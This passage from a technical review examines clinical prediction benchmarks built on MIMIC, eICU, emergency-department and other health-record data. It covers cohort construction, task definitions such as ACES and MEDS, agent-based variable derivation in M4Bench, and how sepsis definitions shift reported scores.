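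The inputs differ in a way that changes the phenotyping task. The 20 eICU variables include the diagnosis on admission, while Harutyunyan and colleagues' 17 contain no diagnosis. Sheikhalishahi and colleagues tested the numerical and categorical variables separately. The seven categorical variables are the admission diagnosis, ethnicity, gender and four consciousness scores. Used alone, they gave an average AUROC of 0.781 over the 25 conditions, against 0.663 for the vital signs and other numerical variables. For septicaemia (blood poisoning) the figures were 0.911 and 0.706. The admission diagnosis probably accounts for most of this gap, since a model given the doctor's reason for admission is partly translating it into a billing code.

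Sheikhalishahi and colleagues argue that data from many hospitals make results more general. That seems right about the mix of patients, but it's less clear that the scores would carry over to a new hospital. The researchers describe ordinary five-fold cross-validation and don't mention holding out whole hospitals, so the test patients would come largely from hospitals that also supplied training patients.

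### Code that builds the cohort

A shared pipeline standardizes the tedious work of turning raw records into model inputs. The Boston hospital behind MIMIC-III changed its software in 2008, so the database stores heart rate under item number 211 for earlier patients and 220045 for later ones. A model that reads the raw item numbers treats these as two variables, each missing for a large share of patients. Wang and colleagues merged such duplicates using a handwritten table, which reduced 269 raw measurements to 104 clinical ones. Their pipeline also converts units and averages the readings in each hour.

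MIMIC-Extract handles outliers with two sets of limits per variable, taken from the repository of Harutyunyan and colleagues, which listed the limits but did not apply them in its code. MIMIC-Extract treats a value beyond the outer limits as missing and changes a value between the outer and inner limits to the nearest plausible one. In the default cohort, these rules affected 40,653 measurements, under 0.06% of the total.

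The default MIMIC-Extract cohort has 34,472 patients. It includes each patient's first intensive care stay if the patient was at least 15 years old and the stay lasted at least 12 hours and less than 10 days. Users can change each of these limits with a keyword. MIMIC-Extract therefore gives researchers a common starting point, but two papers that use it have the same cohort only if they used the same settings, which readers can check only if both papers report them.

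Wang and colleagues disagree with the earlier benchmarks about which tasks are worthwhile. They leave out diagnosis codes because the codes carry no times and have more to do with billing than with treatment. They leave out prescriptions as inputs because the database records what doctors ordered, which may differ from what patients took. They also require a gap between the end of the input window and the start of the prediction horizon. In the 48-hour mortality task of Harutyunyan and colleagues, a death at hour 48.5 counts as an outcome to predict, though the staff already know by hour 48 that the patient is dying. MIMIC-Extract's mortality task, by contrast, uses 24 hours of data and includes only patients with at least 30 hours.

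On that task, GRU-D, a GRU variant that handles missing values, had an AUROC of 0.876 for death in hospital. A random forest (an average over many decision trees) had 0.867 and logistic regression 0.856. GRU-D's score is higher than the 0.8625 that Harutyunyan and colleagues first published, and it used half as many hours of data. This doesn't show that GRU-D is the better network, because the two cohorts differ in several ways. For example, MIMIC-Extract excludes stays of ten days or more, and Harutyunyan and colleagues found that their own mortality model did worse the longer the stay.

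MIMIC-Extract also added treatment prediction, which the other pipelines lacked. In its ventilator task, the model takes six hours of data, skips the next six, and predicts whether the patient will go on a ventilator, come off it, stay on or stay off in the four hours after that. Every model scored above 0.98 on the last two outcomes, which are easy to predict because most patients continue as they are. Predicting that a patient will go on a ventilator is harder. A random forest scored 0.871 and an LSTM 0.701, although Wang and colleagues tuned the forest and copied the LSTM's settings from earlier work.

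*Yet Another ICU Benchmark* extends the pipeline idea to several databases. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) describes the benchmark's two code repositories, one that builds the cohorts and labels and one that trains and scores the models. The first relies on *ricu*, an R package that Bennett, Plečko and colleagues (2021) wrote so that researchers would not each have to solve the item-number problem themselves. The package gives each "concept", such as heart rate, a single name and lists where each database stores it. The 2021 version covered about 100 variables and 319,402 intensive care admissions from four sources in Europe and the United States.

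The concepts let a researcher define a kidney injury cohort once and build it in both Boston's and Amsterdam's data. The framework comes with five tasks: death, acute kidney injury, sepsis, kidney function and length of stay. Because the cohort code is separate from the training code, the 2025 study of self-supervised models could add pretraining and a new type of model to the training code while keeping the existing cohort code.

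PyHealth, which reached version 2.0 in 2026, is a Python toolkit with a broader scope. It bundles loaders for many medical datasets with ready-made tasks and models, so a user can assemble an experiment in a few lines of code. Xu and colleagues reasonably group the original PyHealth with tools for preparing and managing health data. A toolkit makes it easy to run the same experiment as someone else, but researchers can still choose different ones. The more options it has, the more precisely a paper needs to report the version and settings used.

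### Benchmarks for pretrained models

The designs above assume that models are trained from scratch, but Wornow and colleagues released the EHRSHOT data with a model that they had pretrained on the records of about 2.6 million Stanford patients. EHRSHOT's 15 tasks include predicting long hospital stays, abnormal laboratory results and new diagnoses. Its 6,739 patients are not limited to people who needed emergency or intensive care, as MIMIC's mostly are.

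They score models "few-shot", giving each model one patient with the outcome and one without, then two of each, and so on up to 128 of each, and finally the whole training set. This produces a curve of score against the number of labelled cases, which is the right thing to measure if pretraining is meant to let a hospital predict a rare disease from a few dozen cases. The pretrained model's lead over gradient-boosted trees was clearest with few labels and shrank as the labels increased.

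*FoMoH* (Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) compares several pretrained models on 14 tasks, using records from Columbia University's medical centre in New York and from MIMIC-IV. The tasks cover patient outcomes and the early detection of acute and chronic disease. It also scores calibration and fairness, which the older benchmarks mostly left out. Calibration is the match between predicted risks and actual outcome rates, which AUROC and AUPRC do not measure. Harutyunyan and colleagues plotted calibration but did not score it. Fairness here means whether a model works equally well for different groups of patients. Outsiders cannot download Columbia's records, so they can repeat only the MIMIC-IV part.

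A published split matters more for pretrained models than for models trained from scratch. If a researcher trains a logistic regression and draws her own random test set, the test patients are new to the model. With a pretrained model, someone else has already chosen some of the training patients. Suppose one group pretrains a model on a random 80% of the 364,627 patients in MIMIC-IV and releases it. If another group then tests it on its own random 20%, about 72,900 patients, the model has already trained on roughly 58,300 of them.

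Pretraining uses no labels, but a model that learns to predict the next entry in a test patient's record has still trained on the entries that later become labels, including deaths and return visits. How much this raises a score depends on how far the model memorises individual patients, which is hard to tell from outside. It is safest for developers to publish the list of patients they kept out of pretraining, and for everyone to test only on those patients. Few-shot scoring is another reason to fix the data, because with eight examples of each class, the score depends heavily on which eight are used. If each paper draws its own examples, part of the difference between two models' scores will be due to chance.

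### Task definitions that travel between hospitals

All of these benchmarks depend on a particular set of records. Most hospitals can't share their records, and a method that does well in Boston may do badly elsewhere. Xu and colleagues want hospitals to share the task while keeping their data on site.

The Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS) is a common format that stores a hospital's records as one long list of events. Each row has a patient number, a time, a code and sometimes a numerical value. *A Collection of Innovations in Medical AI for patient records in 2024* (2025) describes it as a lightweight schema, in contrast to traditional common data models, which prescribe much more. In MEDS form, MIMIC-IV has over 500 million rows. A hospital can keep its local codes, so conversion takes less work than translating everything into a shared vocabulary.

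ACES (Automatic Cohort Extraction System) reads records in this format, along with a short text file that defines a task. One of Xu and colleagues' examples defines death in hospital. In the invented example, the woman with pneumonia left the emergency department for a ward at 19:20. Suppose this was a Monday and the hospital logged her admission at that moment.

1. The file first names its predicates, the events that the task depends on. There are three basic ones, admission, discharge and death, each with the code that this hospital uses for it. A fourth is true when either a discharge or a death occurs.
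2. Next comes the trigger. Every admission starts a candidate row, so hers starts one on Monday at 19:20. If she returns in the spring, that admission starts another.
3. The input window runs from the beginning of her record to 24 hours after the trigger, Tuesday at 19:20. It must contain at least five events. Her emergency visit counts, as would anything from earlier years.
4. A second window, the gap, covers the 48 hours after the trigger, to Wednesday at 19:20. No admission, discharge or death may fall inside it. The window excludes its own first moment, because otherwise the admission that triggered it would break the rule. If she had gone home on Wednesday morning, ACES would discard the row.
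5. The target window starts when the gap ends and runs to the next discharge or death. If that event is a death, the label is 1. She goes home on Saturday, so her label is 0.

ACES returns one row for each admission that meets the criteria, with the patient number, the prediction time, the label, and the start and end of each window. The patient's move to intensive care at 23:40 has no effect because the task configuration file doesn't include such transfers.

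A file like this removes ambiguity that prose can leave. In the caption to the example, Xu and colleagues describe the input rule as "more than 5 records". The file sets a minimum of five, so an admission with exactly five events stays in. The difference is tiny here, but differences of this kind made older cohorts impossible to rebuild. With the file, a reader can see which rule the program applied.

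The file also makes questionable choices easier to spot. If the prediction is made on Tuesday evening, when the input window closes, the cohort depends on who is still in hospital on Wednesday evening, which nobody knows yet. The score therefore describes patients whom a doctor could not pick out at the time of the prediction. MIMIC-Extract's 30-hour rule has a milder version of the same problem.

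A task definition can be exact and still be wrong. Xu and colleagues divided MIMIC-IV into seven parts and ran nine example tasks on one of them, which had 47,954 patients. Death within 30 days of discharge produced 68,547 rows, about as many as expected from a seventh of a database with 546,028 admissions. Return to hospital within 30 days of discharge produced 464,821 rows from only 18,908 patients, or about 25 each. That is more rows than there can be discharges, so the definition presumably creates several rows for each one. Another task, on heart function after an electrocardiogram, produced only 17 rows. Anyone who runs these files will get the same row counts, which is useful, but they should check the counts before training on the data.

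To move an ACES task to another hospital, a researcher replaces only the codes in the first step. Xu and colleagues distinguish exact reproduction, on the same public data, from conceptual reproduction, on private data. Conceptual reproduction is weaker because one hospital may log an admission when the patient reaches the ward and another when she enters the emergency department. Every window in the task would then start hours earlier at the second hospital, and ACES can't detect the difference. ACES also can't yet read free text such as doctors' notes, so a task that depends on free text needs extra work by the user.

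MEDS-DEV, where DEV stands for "decentralized, extensible validation", builds a benchmark out of these parts. Researchers contribute task definitions and training recipes, which are the code that trains a model. Each participating site runs them on its own records, where it can train its own copy of the model, and reports the scores. Xu and colleagues argue that this is the only way to learn which methods are likely to work on a new hospital's private data, because public datasets are few and come from a narrow range of places.

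Outsiders cannot check a score from a site with private data. They have to trust that the site mapped its codes, split its data and ran the software correctly. Scores from different sites also cannot be ranked together. Comparing two methods within one site is still fair, and a method that wins at most sites has better support than one that wins only on MIMIC.

### Can AI agents derive the variables?

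Much of the remaining work is deriving variables that no database stores directly. Researchers have to work out whether a patient has sepsis, or how badly her organs are failing, from dozens of raw measurements, making choices at each step. AI agents that write and run database code could take over this work. *M4Bench* (Ill, Al Attrach and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do this correctly on 28 derivations, 26 on MIMIC-IV and two on eICU, including organ failure scores, stages of kidney injury, suspected infection and hours on a ventilator.

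An agent receives a copy of the database without the answers and must write a table. Ill and colleagues compare it with a reference table, which they adapted from the public code that many MIMIC researchers use. Their main score is

$$R = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\frac{m_c}{|K| + e + d}$$

where $C$ is the set of columns they score, $m_c$ is the number of rows whose value in column $c$ matches the reference, $|K|$ is the number of rows in the reference, and $e$ and $d$ count the extra and duplicate rows. If the reference has 100 rows and an agent returns all of them correctly plus 25 that do not belong, it scores 100/125, or 0.8. A separate strict check asks whether every column passes a threshold of its own.

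Given only the task and the database, two OpenAI models (GPT 5.4 Mini and GPT 5.5) averaged 0.703. Ill and colleagues then gave them a "skill" for each task, a written guide to the rules, item numbers and time windows. Two clinicians had reviewed the guides. The average rose to 0.839, and 26 of the 28 tasks improved. The average for two Anthropic models rose from 0.747 to 0.867.

Results were much worse under the strict check. The OpenAI models passed it in 13 of 280 runs (5%) without the guide and 25 of 280 (9%) with it. The agents mostly found the right rows but filled in some wrong values. Of the 522 failed runs, 468 covered the required rows and missed only a threshold for values. These models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, so current agents may well do better.

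Control conditions show that the agents could mostly find their way around the database but needed the clinical definition spelled out. On ten tasks, a guide to the wrong task made almost no difference (0.554, against 0.553 with no guide). On eight tasks, a complete statement of the clinical rules, without item numbers or advice about the database, raised the score by 0.162. The full guide added another 0.024, which could be chance. Ill and colleagues picked these subsets by hand and found that they favour tasks where guidance helps a lot, so the effect on all 28 tasks would be smaller.

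In the most informative control, the agents received the reference code itself. Their average score on those ten tasks was about the same as with the written guide (0.837 against 0.833), but 49 of 100 runs passed the strict check, compared with 7 of 100 with the guide. The guide was careful and clinicians had checked it, but agents using it usually came close to the reference table without fully matching it. The code led to more full matches even though some of the tables it refers to were missing in the harder tasks and the agents had to adapt it.

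An answer can match the reference and still be clinically wrong. The reviewers found that the public code for organ failure counts an organ with no measurements as healthy, that the code for blood pressure drugs omits angiotensin II, and that the rule for suspected infection probably includes too many patients. Ill and colleagues kept these conventions because changing them would have meant rerunning the affected tasks. An agent that added the missing drug would lose points.

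## What does the emergency department benchmark contain, and what did it find?

Xie and colleagues built the first public benchmark for emergency departments in 2022, using MIMIC-IV-ED. Emergency departments take whoever arrives, and a nurse has to sort patients within minutes on very little information. Intensive care benchmarks include only patients whom a doctor has already judged ill enough for an intensive care bed.

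### From raw tables to 441,437 visits

The raw database stores visits, triage readings, later vital signs, drugs and diagnoses in separate tables. Xie and colleagues use patient and admission numbers to join the other tables to the visits table, and add earlier hospital and intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV. The merged table has 448,972 visits by 216,877 patients and, according to the *mimic4ed benchmark* code repository, 81 variables. They then exclude 7,535 visits because the patient was under 18 or the triage level was missing, which leaves 441,437.

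The benchmark handles outliers with the MIMIC-Extract procedure, which deletes impossible values and moves implausible ones to the nearest plausible value. The limits come from the code of Harutyunyan and colleagues. The instructions in the benchmark's repository describe only the move to the nearest valid value, so the code is the better guide for anyone who wants the same inputs.

The median from the training set then fills every gap, so a filled-in heart rate looks the same as a measured one in the model's input. This may discard information, because staff can have a reason for skipping a measurement. Xie and colleagues concede that the method may hide structure in the data and suggest that later users try a better one.

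The benchmark also turns the patient's stated complaint into ten yes-or-no columns. Chest pain is marked for 30,756 visits and cough for 9,269, but shortness of breath for only 1,285, or 0.3%, which is implausibly low for an emergency department. Nurses type the complaint as free text, so the search that fills these columns probably misses abbreviations and synonyms such as "dyspnea". The 71-year-old woman in the invented example, who arrived short of breath, could easily have a zero in the shortness-of-breath column.

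The fixed test set has 88,287 visits by 65,169 patients. Xie and colleagues split the data by visit, not by patient, so some patients are in both the training and test sets.

### Three outcomes

| Task | The label is 1 if the patient | Prediction time | Visits with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitalization | goes from the emergency department to an inpatient bed | triage | 208,976 (47.3%) |
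| Critical outcome | dies in hospital, or moves to intensive care within 12 hours | triage | 26,174 (5.9%) |
| Return visit | comes back to the emergency department within 72 hours | on leaving the department | 15,299 (3.5%) |

Of the 26,174 visits with the critical outcome, 24,607 involved a transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, and only 1,567 (6%) were hospital deaths without such a transfer. A model can therefore score well on this task while predicting death poorly.

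The 3.5% return rate is based on all visits, including the 47% that ended in a hospital admission, and few of those patients can come back to the emergency department within three days. Among visits that did not lead to admission, the rate could be as high as 6.6%. Xie and colleagues don't state whether the test set for this task includes admitted patients. The chance level for AUPRC is 0.033 if it does and up to 0.063 if it doesn't.

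### The scores

The simplest baseline is the triage level a nurse assigns on the five-level Emergency Severity Index. Early warning scores such as NEWS (National Early Warning Score) and CART (Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage) need no training data. AutoScore picks a few variables from the training data and converts them into points that a doctor could add by hand. The neural networks are a multilayer perceptron (the simplest kind), a long short-term memory network (LSTM), and Med2Vec, which also uses diagnosis codes from the past five years.

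Each cell gives AUROC / AUPRC on the 88,287 test visits from MIMIC-IV-ED.

| Method | Hospitalization | Critical outcome | Return visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's triage level | 0.711 / 0.632 | 0.804 / 0.194 | – |
| NEWS | 0.581 / 0.555 | 0.634 / 0.141 | – |
| CART | 0.675 / 0.618 | 0.707 / 0.141 | – |
| AutoScore | 0.793 / 0.756 | 0.846 / 0.278 | 0.673 / 0.114 |
| Logistic regression | 0.806 / 0.770 | 0.864 / 0.321 | 0.683 / 0.153 |
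| Random forest | 0.819 / 0.787 | 0.875 / 0.380 | 0.666 / 0.150 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.819 / 0.793 | 0.880 / 0.387 | 0.700 / 0.162 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.822 / 0.796 | 0.883 / 0.389 | 0.696 / 0.165 |
| Med2Vec | 0.813 / 0.782 | 0.848 / 0.301 | 0.673 / 0.139 |
| LSTM | – | – | 0.694 / 0.150 |

On the critical outcome, the best models outperform the triage level alone by almost 0.08. The models had the nurse's triage level among their inputs, so this gap measures what vital signs, complaints and medical history add to the nurse's judgement. In the random forest, the triage level was the second most important variable for hospitalization and the fourth for the critical outcome.

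The triage level also loses AUROC because it has only five values, so many patients tie. Xie and colleagues publish the number of critical outcomes at each level, which is enough to recompute the AUROC by pairing every critical visit in the cohort with every non-critical one. The critical patient has the more urgent level in 68.0% of pairs and the less urgent one in 6.5%. The other 25.5% are ties, which count as half, so the total is 0.807, close to the 0.804 on the test set. When the two patients had different levels, the critical patient had the more urgent one 91% of the time. A model that gives nearly every patient a different score also gains points by ordering people within a level. That is useful for managing a queue, but it's a different skill from identifying a sick patient whom the nurse missed.

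The triage level reflects the nurse's forecast of workload as well as the danger to the patient. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), a study of language models, describes a level 3 patient as stable but likely to need several resources, such as laboratory tests and imaging.

For each method, Xie and colleagues picked the cutoff that best balances sensitivity (the share of critical patients flagged) against specificity (the share of other patients not flagged). For the triage level, this means flagging levels 1 and 2, which covers about 34,400 visits in the test set, including about 4,460 of the 5,126 critical ones. Gradient boosting at its own cutoff flags about 21,600 visits, including about 4,150 critical ones. It raises about 12,800 fewer flags but misses about 310 more critical patients. Lowering its cutoff would catch more of them but also raise more flags. A department would have to choose the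 cutoff itself, because the AUROC doesn't determine it.

The warning scores did worst, but MIMIC-IV-ED has no measure of consciousness, so Xie and colleagues had to calculate some of them without all of their components. I would treat their results as a lower bound on how well the scores perform.

### What the small gaps show

Logistic regression, gradient boosting and the multilayer perceptron have AUROCs within 0.02 of each other on all three tasks. The confidence intervals of the top two models overlap on every task, so their order is not informative. The gap between logistic regression and gradient boosting looks more reliable on the critical outcome, where AUPRC is 0.321 for logistic regression and 0.387 for gradient boosting. This suggests that gradient boosting is better among the patients with the highest predicted risk, who are flagged first.

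Xie and colleagues ran the standard methods with the default settings of a common software package. Gradient boosting had 100 trees, for example, and the perceptron went through the training data 20 times. Careful tuning could probably improve several results in the table.

The benchmark also offers little data that would favor neural networks. Triage provides one set of vital signs, and the models receive 64 inputs per visit, most of which people have already summarized. An LSTM is designed for sequences, so Xie and colleagues could use it only to predict return visits, with seven variables measured repeatedly during the stay. It came within 0.006 of gradient boosting. Med2Vec received 7,930 diagnosis codes in addition to the 64 inputs and took about 17 minutes to train for the critical outcome, compared with one minute for gradient boosting, but it scored below logistic regression. The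 64 inputs already include the patient's chronic illnesses, so the codes probably repeated much of the information the simpler models had.

Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, ran TabPFN, a neural network pretrained for prediction from tables, on hospitalization, the critical outcome and its two components. Without tuning, it reached AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.88, about the same as the best models of 2022. This most likely means that triage data can't support an AUROC much above 0.88 on the critical outcome, whichever method a researcher picks.

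The 0.700 for return visits needs more caution. The repository tells users to download version 1.0 of MIMIC-IV-ED, in which an error made stays that did not lead to a hospital admission appear to last minutes or less. Johnson and colleagues corrected the error in version 2.0. In the random forest for return visits, length of stay was almost as important as age, the top input. If the benchmark calculated length of stay from the faulty times, it mostly recorded whether the patient was admitted.

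### What the data lack

The benchmark lacks consciousness scores, variables for intubation or resuscitation in the emergency department, and data on income or education. It also covers a single hospital in Boston, so it can't show whether a method that does well there does well elsewhere.

The first version of the data recorded only deaths in hospital. A patient who was sent home and died there the next day would have a label of 0 on all three tasks, although sending such a patient home is the mistake a triage model should most help to prevent. According to MIMIC's version history, a June 2022 release added dates of death from state records, which raised the number of intensive care patients with a known date of death from 8,223 to 23,844. Including these deaths makes the outcome more meaningful, but the scores above do not apply to the changed outcome.

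### Admission is a decision

Hospital admission is a doctor's decision that depends on the illness, but also on free beds, local habits and whether anyone can look after the patient at home. Doctors admitted 36% of the patients at triage level 3 and sent the rest elsewhere, mostly home. Hospital rules also affect who counts as admitted, because Xie and colleagues include patients who moved to an observation bed only if the hospital later admitted them.

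A model trained on the admission labels learns to predict which patients doctors in Boston admitted. This is useful for planning beds, but using it to decide who needs a bed is circular, because the labels include any habit doctors had of admitting some patients too readily and others too rarely. Most cases of the critical outcome have the same problem, because transfer to intensive care is also a doctor's decision.

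The best evidence on this point comes from a second emergency benchmark, *Multimodal Clinical Benchmark for Emergency Care (MC-BEC)* (Chen, Kansal and colleagues, 2023), built on 102,731 visits to Stanford's emergency department. One of its tasks is to predict whether a patient will be sent home or admitted at the end of the visit. Chen and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees on progressively more kinds of data. They excluded orders that give the decision away, such as a consultation with the admitting service. With basic information, diagnoses and medications, the AUPRC was 0.71, where chance is 0.37. Adding the remaining orders that doctors had placed during the visit raised it to 0.79, the largest single gain. Withholding these orders from the finished model lowered its score from 0.82 to 0.73, while withholding any other kind of data lowered it by at most 0.02. This suggests the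 model was largely using a doctor's earlier decisions to predict the same doctor's final one.

Another MC-BEC task, predicting decompensation, avoids much of this difficulty. Decompensation means that a patient with normal vital signs develops a heart rate above 110, a mean arterial pressure below 65 or an oxygen saturation below 90%. The model uses data from the first 15 minutes after the patient reaches a room to predict decompensation in the next 60, 90 or 120 minutes. Monitors record these events regardless of the doctor's judgment, though treatment can still prevent them. The AUPRC for the 60-minute horizon was 0.33, against a chance level of 0.11. Adding orders, laboratory results and X-ray reports to a model trained on all the tasks lowered its performance on this one, which rose again only when continuous monitoring data were added.

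*Can LLMs Rank?* treats the nurse's triage level as the correct answer and tests whether language models can reproduce it for 500 visits in MIMIC-IV-ED. The triage level is thus both a baseline and a model input in one study, and the label in another.

### Later emergency benchmarks

Chen and colleagues' benchmark, MC-BEC, improved on the 2022 design by keeping all of a patient's visits on the same side of the data split. Its main metric is AUPRC, and it also measures how models perform when one type of data is missing. Outsiders could not download the data until 2025, when PhysioNet released MC-MED. That release has 118,385 visits, about 15,600 more than the benchmark, so the published MC-BEC scores come from a different cohort than the one researchers can now obtain.

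*Enhancing clinical decision support with physiological waveforms* (Lopez Alcaraz, Bouma and Strodthoff, 2024) adds the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to the Boston data. The resulting benchmark, MDS-ED, covers 121,195 visits by adults who had an ECG within 90 minutes of arrival. Models use all the data from those 90 minutes to predict 1,428 diagnoses and 15 kinds of deterioration, such as cardiac arrest, mechanical ventilation and death within periods of up to a year. Lopez Alcaraz and colleagues fill missing values with the median, as Xie and colleagues do, but add a column that marks each filled value.

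| Inputs | Model | Average AUROC, diagnoses | Average AUROC, deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs, laboratory results and other routine data | gradient-boosted trees | 0.747 | 0.837 |
| Routine data and measurements taken from the ECG | gradient-boosted trees | 0.769 | 0.866 |
| Routine data and the raw ECG signal | neural network | 0.826 | 0.912 |

Lopez Alcaraz and colleagues attribute the improvement in the last row to the raw signal. The signal probably explains much of it, but that row also uses a different type of model, and they did not run the neural network on routine data alone. The average also includes some very rare events. They report 99 cases of death in hospital, fewer than the 816 deaths within 24 hours, so the label must be narrower than its name implies. If the 99 cases are spread evenly, the test set, a twentieth of the data, has about five of them.

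The MDS-ED cohort is defined by an early ECG, so it consists of patients whom staff were worried about or at least wanted to check. About 12% of its samples were followed by intensive care within 24 hours, compared with 5.6% of visits within 12 hours in the 2022 benchmark.

### Did later studies keep the cohort and the test set?

Knauer and Rodner used the tasks from Xie and colleagues and tested on the same 88,287 visits, so their scores can be compared with the 2022 scores. Their count of training patients also shows that, because the data are split by visit, at least 30,880 of the 65,169 people in the test set are also in the training set.

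Most other researchers made their own cohorts. *Emergency Department Decision Support using Clinical Pseudo-notes* (2024), which turns records into text for a language model, uses 400,019 visits and its own random split. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* excludes some patients, including those who left against medical advice, and uses 393,576 visits. *MedJev* (2026) defines two new tasks at triage, predicting admission and predicting where the patient goes next. *Validating Emergency Department Admission Predictions Based on Local Data Through MIMIC-IV* (2025) lists earlier studies on the Boston data with 280,000, 297,807, 391,472 and 440,285 records.

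The most careful of the recent studies also departs from the benchmark. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, make their predictions three hours after arrival, so they include only patients still in the department then. This leaves 347,036 stays in MIMIC-IV-ED, from which they drew 100,000. Their severe outcome resembles the benchmark's 2022 critical outcome and has a similar rate (6.2%), but they count the 12 hours to intensive care from when the patient leaves the emergency department, while Xie and colleagues give no starting point.

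| Study | Visits | What the model predicts | Test set of Xie and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knauer and Rodner | 88,287 in the test set | hospitalization, critical outcome and its two parts | yes |
| *Emergency Department Decision Support using Clinical Pseudo-notes* | 400,019 | where the patient goes next, among others | no |
| *Auditor models* | 393,576 | a bad outcome after triage | no |
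| Lopez Alcaraz and colleagues | 121,195 | 1,443 diagnoses and events | no |
| Siddappa and colleagues | 100,000 | admission; intensive care or death | no |
| *Can LLMs Rank?* | 500 | the nurse's triage level | no |

One reason is that researchers who start from the current release can't obtain the original test set, because visits were withdrawn in 2023. Many also have questions that the benchmark can't answer. Siddappa and colleagues, for example, studied what happens to patients without laboratory results when a hospital adds those results to its model. They had the model flag the 20% of visits with the highest predicted risk of admission. Among admitted patients who had no results yet, the updated model flagged 4.9% in Boston and 4.2% at Stanford, while a model retrained on the old inputs flagged 22.6% and 18.8%. The updated model still caught more admitted patients overall, so a benchmark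 that reports one average score would have recorded an improvement. A separate alert threshold for patients without results recovered most or all of the loss.

MC-MED may work better as a common test because PhysioNet distributes it with two splits, one random and one by date. No patient appears on both sides of either split. Siddappa and colleagues used the date-based split as an extra check, but drew ten random splits of their own for their main results.

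## How much do cohort and outcome definitions change the scores?

Researchers who choose their own cohort, as most users of the Boston emergency data did, also affect how hard the prediction is. The cohort rules determine which patients a model has to tell apart, and the outcome definition determines which of them count as cases. Changing either can change a score more than switching to a better model. Most of the evidence comes from studies of sepsis, because researchers define it in many ways.

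### Why easy patients raise the AUROC

AUROC averages over all pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without. Suppose the patients without the outcome, the negatives, fall into several groups. The overall AUROC is then the average of the AUROCs against each group, weighted by the size of the group:

$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_k \frac{n_{0k}}{n_0}\,\text{AUROC}_k$$

Here $n_{0k}$ is the number of negatives in group $k$, $n_0$ is the total number of negatives, and $\text{AUROC}_k$ compares all patients who have the outcome with only the negatives in group $k$.

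In an invented example, a model has an AUROC of 0.70 on a cohort of 100 patients who develop sepsis and 900 who don't but are nearly as ill. The researchers then relax an exclusion rule, which adds 1,000 patients who are recovering well from minor problems and don't develop sepsis. The model distinguishes the sepsis patients from these new patients with an AUROC of 0.95. Its AUROC on the whole cohort is therefore (900 × 0.70 + 1,000 × 0.95) / 1,900, or 0.83, although it gives the original 1,000 patients the same risks as before. If another team tests a better model on the original cohort and gets 0.75, readers who compare the two papers will pick the worse model.

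AUPRC, by contrast, can only fall or stay the same when negatives are added, and in this example its chance level halves from 0.10 to 0.05. If one cohort gives a higher AUROC but a lower AUPRC than another, easy negatives are a likely reason.

A patient without sepsis can also be an easy or a hard negative, depending on when researchers look. Such a patient has no onset time, so researchers must choose a moment at which to compare them with patients who have sepsis. Moor, Rieck and colleagues (2021), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 16 gave no details of how they chose that moment. One team first used the moment of discharge, when most patients are stable. Its scores dropped sharply when it instead compared patients the same fraction of the way through their stays.

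### Three readings of one sepsis definition

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. Hospital databases don't record when it begins, so researchers must infer this from other entries. Under the 2016 Sepsis-3 definition, a patient has sepsis if doctors suspect an infection and the SOFA score, which adds up points for failing organs, rises by at least two. The definition does not specify the hour of onset.

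Studies that apply Sepsis-3 to the same database can still have very different cohorts. In the review by Moor and colleagues, one MIMIC-III study had 1,840 sepsis cases and another had 570. Both included patients aged 15 or over from the hospital's newer software system, and both required onset at least seven hours into intensive care. Moor and colleagues can't explain the gap because 19 of the 21 studies that derived their labels by computer did not release their code.

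Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, measured what the choice of onset time does to the scores. They treated infection as suspected when staff took a blood culture and gave antibiotics close together, and dated the suspicion to whichever came first. They then compared three onset rules on MIMIC-III:

- H1: onset is when the SOFA score has risen by two points.
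- H2: onset is when doctors first suspect infection.
- H3: onset is the earlier of the two.

The onset rule also changes who is in the cohort, because Cohen and colleagues excluded anyone whose sepsis began within four hours of entering intensive care. If a patient's SOFA score rises at hour 3 and her blood culture follows at hour 12, H1 and H3 exclude her because they set her onset at hour 3, while H2 sets it at hour 12 and keeps her in. H3 removes the most patients, because either event in the first four hours is enough to exclude them. The number of sepsis admissions ranged from 867 to 2,178, depending on the onset rule and on how far from the suspected infection they looked for the SOFA rise.

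For each onset rule, they trained gradient-boosted trees, an LSTM and a modified version of the Cox model, a standard way to analyse the time until an event. Every hour, each model estimated the risk of sepsis within the next six hours. The table gives the test AUROCs. The lower three rows show the results when the strict H3 exclusions were applied under every rule.

| Exclusions | Onset rule | Gradient boosting | LSTM | Cox model |
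|---|---|---|---|---|
| each rule's own | H1, organ failure | 0.832 | 0.805 | 0.799 |
| each rule's own | H2, suspected infection | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| each rule's own | H3, earlier of the two | 0.829 | 0.793 | 0.780 |
| the same for all | H1 | 0.832 | 0.796 | 0.785 |
| the same for all | H2 | 0.851 | 0.805 | 0.795 |
| the same for all | H3 | 0.829 | 0.793 | 0.780 |

Gradient boosting came first and the Cox model last in every row. With each rule's own exclusions, switching models under one rule changed the AUROC by 0.025 to 0.049, while switching rules for one model changed it by 0.040 to 0.064. The Cox model under H2 (0.844) outscored gradient boosting under H3 (0.829). If two teams published those scores separately, they would lead readers to prefer the Cox model, the weakest of the three methods.

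The lower rows show that much of this came from differences in which patients each definition excluded. With the same exclusions for all, the spread across rules shrinks from 0.063 to 0.012 for the LSTM and from 0.064 to 0.015 for the Cox model, but only by about half for gradient boosting, from 0.040 to 0.022. The misleading comparison also disappears, since the Cox model under H2 now scores 0.795, well below gradient boosting under H3.

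Other details had smaller or simpler effects. Changing the time window for the SOFA rise altered the cohort size considerably but barely changed the curves. Counting cultures of other specimens as well as blood lowered every model's score. Gradient boosting fell from 0.869 to 0.847 under H2 and from 0.829 to 0.801 under H3. The test sets had only 140 to 317 sepsis admissions, so the smallest gaps in the table could be due to chance.

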